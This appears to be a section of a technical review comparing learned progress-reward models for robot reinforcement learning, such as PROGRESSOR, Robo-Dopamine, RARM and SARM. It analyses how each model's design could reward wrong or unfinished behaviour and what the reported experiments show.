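### Lowering scores on the robot's own attempts

*PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps updating the reward model while the policy trains. The model compares the current image with a start image and a goal image, and predicts a normal distribution over progress, with mean μ. On expert videos, it learns the usual fraction of elapsed time. On images from the robot's own attempts, it learns a target of 0.9μ, slightly below its current prediction, a technique called push-back.

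Repeated updates drive the score of an unfamiliar image towards zero, while expert labels hold up the scores of images that also occur in demonstrations. A simplified calculation shows how strong this support is. Suppose the network minimises squared error, an image has the expert label y, and a share p of its training examples comes from the robot's attempts. Its score then settles at

$$\mu = \frac{(1-p)\,y}{(1-p) + 0.1\,p}.$$

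| Share of examples from the robot's attempts | Score of a finished task (y = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0 |

Push-back therefore penalises real success that looks different from the demonstrations. A half-finished task that closely resembles the demonstrations could keep a score of 0.45, while a task finished in an unusual position falls to 0.34, so finishing would lower the robot's score. The 2021 proximity reward had the same weakness.

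Ayalew and colleagues trained policies with and without push-back on six simulated tasks, with five seeds each. Push-back improved results on several tasks, most clearly door opening and hammering. On the simplest task, reaching for a point, the policy did very well after a tenth of the training and then got worse. The decline was smaller without push-back. They suspect that the updates had started to penalise good behaviour. This agrees with the calculation, but they didn't test it separately.

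Tan, Adineera and Kim use a variant in *ProgAgent* that pulls predictions on the robot's attempts towards a wide distribution centred on zero. The target is zero from the start, but the wide distribution makes the pull on the mean gentler. Removing the pull lowered success on closing a window, the only task in that comparison. The full system succeeded 72.6% of the time on this task, compared with 72.4% for a competitor that replays old experience, so it remains largely unclear whether this variant gives a better reward overall. The paper also compares predicted progress in successful and failed attempts, but it mostly describes what the curves are expected to show, so this adds little evidence that the method prevents reward hacking.

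### Ignoring predictions that look unreliable

A training loop can also leave the model alone and ignore some of its predictions. Tan and colleagues offer this as an option in *Robo-Dopamine*. Their model estimates progress once from the start of the task, $\Phi_F$, and once back from the goal, $\Phi_B$. The two should agree in familiar situations and diverge in strange ones. With $\bar\Phi$ as their average, the weight of a new estimate is

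$$w = e^{-\alpha\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{|\Phi_B - \Phi_F|}{\bar\Phi + \epsilon},$$

where α sets the sensitivity and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The stored progress then changes by

$$\Phi_t = \Phi_{t-1} + \frac{w}{2}\big(\bar\Phi - \Phi_{t-1} + \delta_t\big),$$

where $\delta_t$ is a direct estimate of the change since the previous frame.

With α = 5, stored progress of 0.5 and $\delta_t$ = 0.1, estimates of 0.58 and 0.62 give a weight of 0.98, and stored progress rises to 0.60. Estimates of 0.3 and 0.9 have the same average but a weight of only 0.007, so stored progress stays at 0.50 and the robot can't benefit from an image on which the estimates disagree so much.

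Dividing by $\bar\Phi$ makes the check much weaker near the end of a task. With the same α, the pair of estimates 0.1 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.007, while 0.8 and 1.0, which are also 0.2 apart, get 0.78. Tan and colleagues want the check to be strict early on because precise guidance matters most there. But a false success at the end does more damage than an early error, since it stops the episode and earns the success reward.

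Ignoring doubtful estimates can also hide real setbacks. If the two estimates diverge when a peg falls out of view, stored progress stays high and the reward doesn't penalize the drop. Both estimates come from one network, so both can be wrong in the same way. The ablations showed large benefits from averaging several estimates and from the γ correction, but they didn't test this weighting separately, so its effect is unknown.

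Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, give more evidence for a similar idea. Their model learned from ordinary videos to compare five-frame clips. For a new task it needs one successful demonstration, which it divides into overlapping clips with progress values $\pi_j$ from 0 to 1. During practice, it finds the reference clip j that best matches the robot's latest frames, with similarity $g_j$, and applies

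$$p_t = \begin{cases}\pi_j & \text{if } g_j \ge \delta_j \text{ and } \pi_j > p_{t-1},\\ p_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\delta_j$ comes from comparing the demonstration with itself. The reward is 1 whenever $p_t$ increases and 0 otherwise. A robot can't be rewarded twice for the same progress, so repeatedly lifting and dropping an object gains nothing. However, a drop isn't penalised either, and every advance earns the same reward, whatever its size. A robot that matches all 20 clips of a reference in turn earns 20, while one that moves fast enough to match only every second clip earns 10. Unlike the steps-to-go reward, this can favour slower work unless discounting or a success reward offsets it.

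In one pair of cloth-folding attempts, adding the confidence threshold cut the failed attempt's reward from 1.89 times that of the successful attempt to half. When Yang and colleagues trained policies without the threshold on two simulated tasks, with five seeds each, success fell. A threshold that was too strict also hurt, because it withheld reward for useful progress.

The full method also did well on a real two-armed robot. After 90 practice attempts, these were the successes in 30 trials:

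| Task | No practice | Success reward only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the handover task, Robometer's reward led to a worse policy than a reward for success alone, so a dense reward can hurt if its predictions are poor. RARM's lead over Robometer can't be attributed to the threshold alone, because RARM's demonstration, comparison method and reward formula also differ from Robometer's.

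Relying on a single demonstration is still a limitation, because a valid solution that looks nothing like it receives no progress reward. Repetitive tasks are also difficult, because similar images occur at several levels of progress. If the robot has to wipe a table three times, the first wipe might match the third and be rewarded too early. Yang and colleagues also warn that camera images may not show small changes in contact or grip.

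### Dividing the task into stages

Stage-aware rewards divide a task into stages, which gives the model more structure than a single instruction does. Suppose one demonstrator spends the first half of a recording flattening a towel and another spends the first quarter. Labels based on elapsed time give the flat towel a progress of 0.5 in one recording and 0.25 in the other. If "flatten" is a stage with a fixed share of the task, the flat towel gets the same label in both recordings.

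*SARM* (2025) describes two earlier, less flexible methods: DrS, which needs the simulator's full state and a separate network for every stage, and REDS, whose reward rises in steps and generalises poorly when attempts proceed at different speeds. SARM predicts a continuous progress curve from images, but someone still has to annotate the stages of each task. Its successor, *SARM2* (2026), replaces task-specific stages with 22 classes based on basic actions and passes the result to the network that estimates value.

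Misidentifying the stage can cause a much larger error than ordinary noise. In a task with four equal stages, mistaking the end of the second stage for the end of the third raises predicted progress from 0.5 to 0.75, so the robot receives as much reward as it would for completing a stage. With a progress-difference reward, the robot loses this gain if the model's later predictions are correct, but keeps it if it finds a position where the model continues to misidentify the stage.

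In the *RoboStep* experiments, wrongly accepting unfinished steps lowered success much more than wrongly rejecting finished ones, so a stage-aware reward should require strong evidence before moving to the next stage. Smoothing the predictions wouldn't prevent a stage error, because the error can persist for many frames.

The list of stages can itself be wrong. Liang and colleagues discuss ProcVLM, which writes out the remaining actions and then estimates progress from them. If the list doesn't name the right object and destination, the model produces a smooth score for the wrong procedure. For example, if the instruction is to open the middle drawer but the list is "grasp the upper handle, pull", a robot that follows the list would appear to make steady progress.

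### Wrong objects remain largely untested

Push-back and RARM's confidence threshold have the most direct evidence of how a repair performs when a policy is optimised against the reward, because policies were trained with and without them, though only in simulation. The comparisons that isolate rewinding, simulated failures and real failure examples used recorded attempts, and ReTVL's policy comparison used weighted cloning. None of these studies reports how often a policy learned to handle the wrong object. Tian and colleagues mention wrong-object grasps among the visible mistakes that failure videos helped GVL recognise, but don't score them separately.

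Most of the mechanisms would probably not have detected that the wrong drawer was opened. A smoothly opening drawer is neither a drop nor a retry, and its images are familiar enough that a model's uncertainty about them would be low. ReWiND trains on videos with mismatched instructions, but Robometer did too and still confused the drawers. RARM compares attempts with a video of the correct drawer, which should help, but it also trains on randomly cropped images to tolerate changes in framing. This may make it less sensitive to which of two similar drawers moved.

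Push-back might do better, because demonstrations of the middle drawer would keep the correct result's score up while the wrong result's score fell. This would work only if the network learned to distinguish the drawers. Otherwise, push-back would lower both scores. *DenseReward*'s simulator would allow a more direct test, because it could plan a grasp for a different object while keeping the instruction, producing the wrong-object failures missing from *DenseReward*'s training data.
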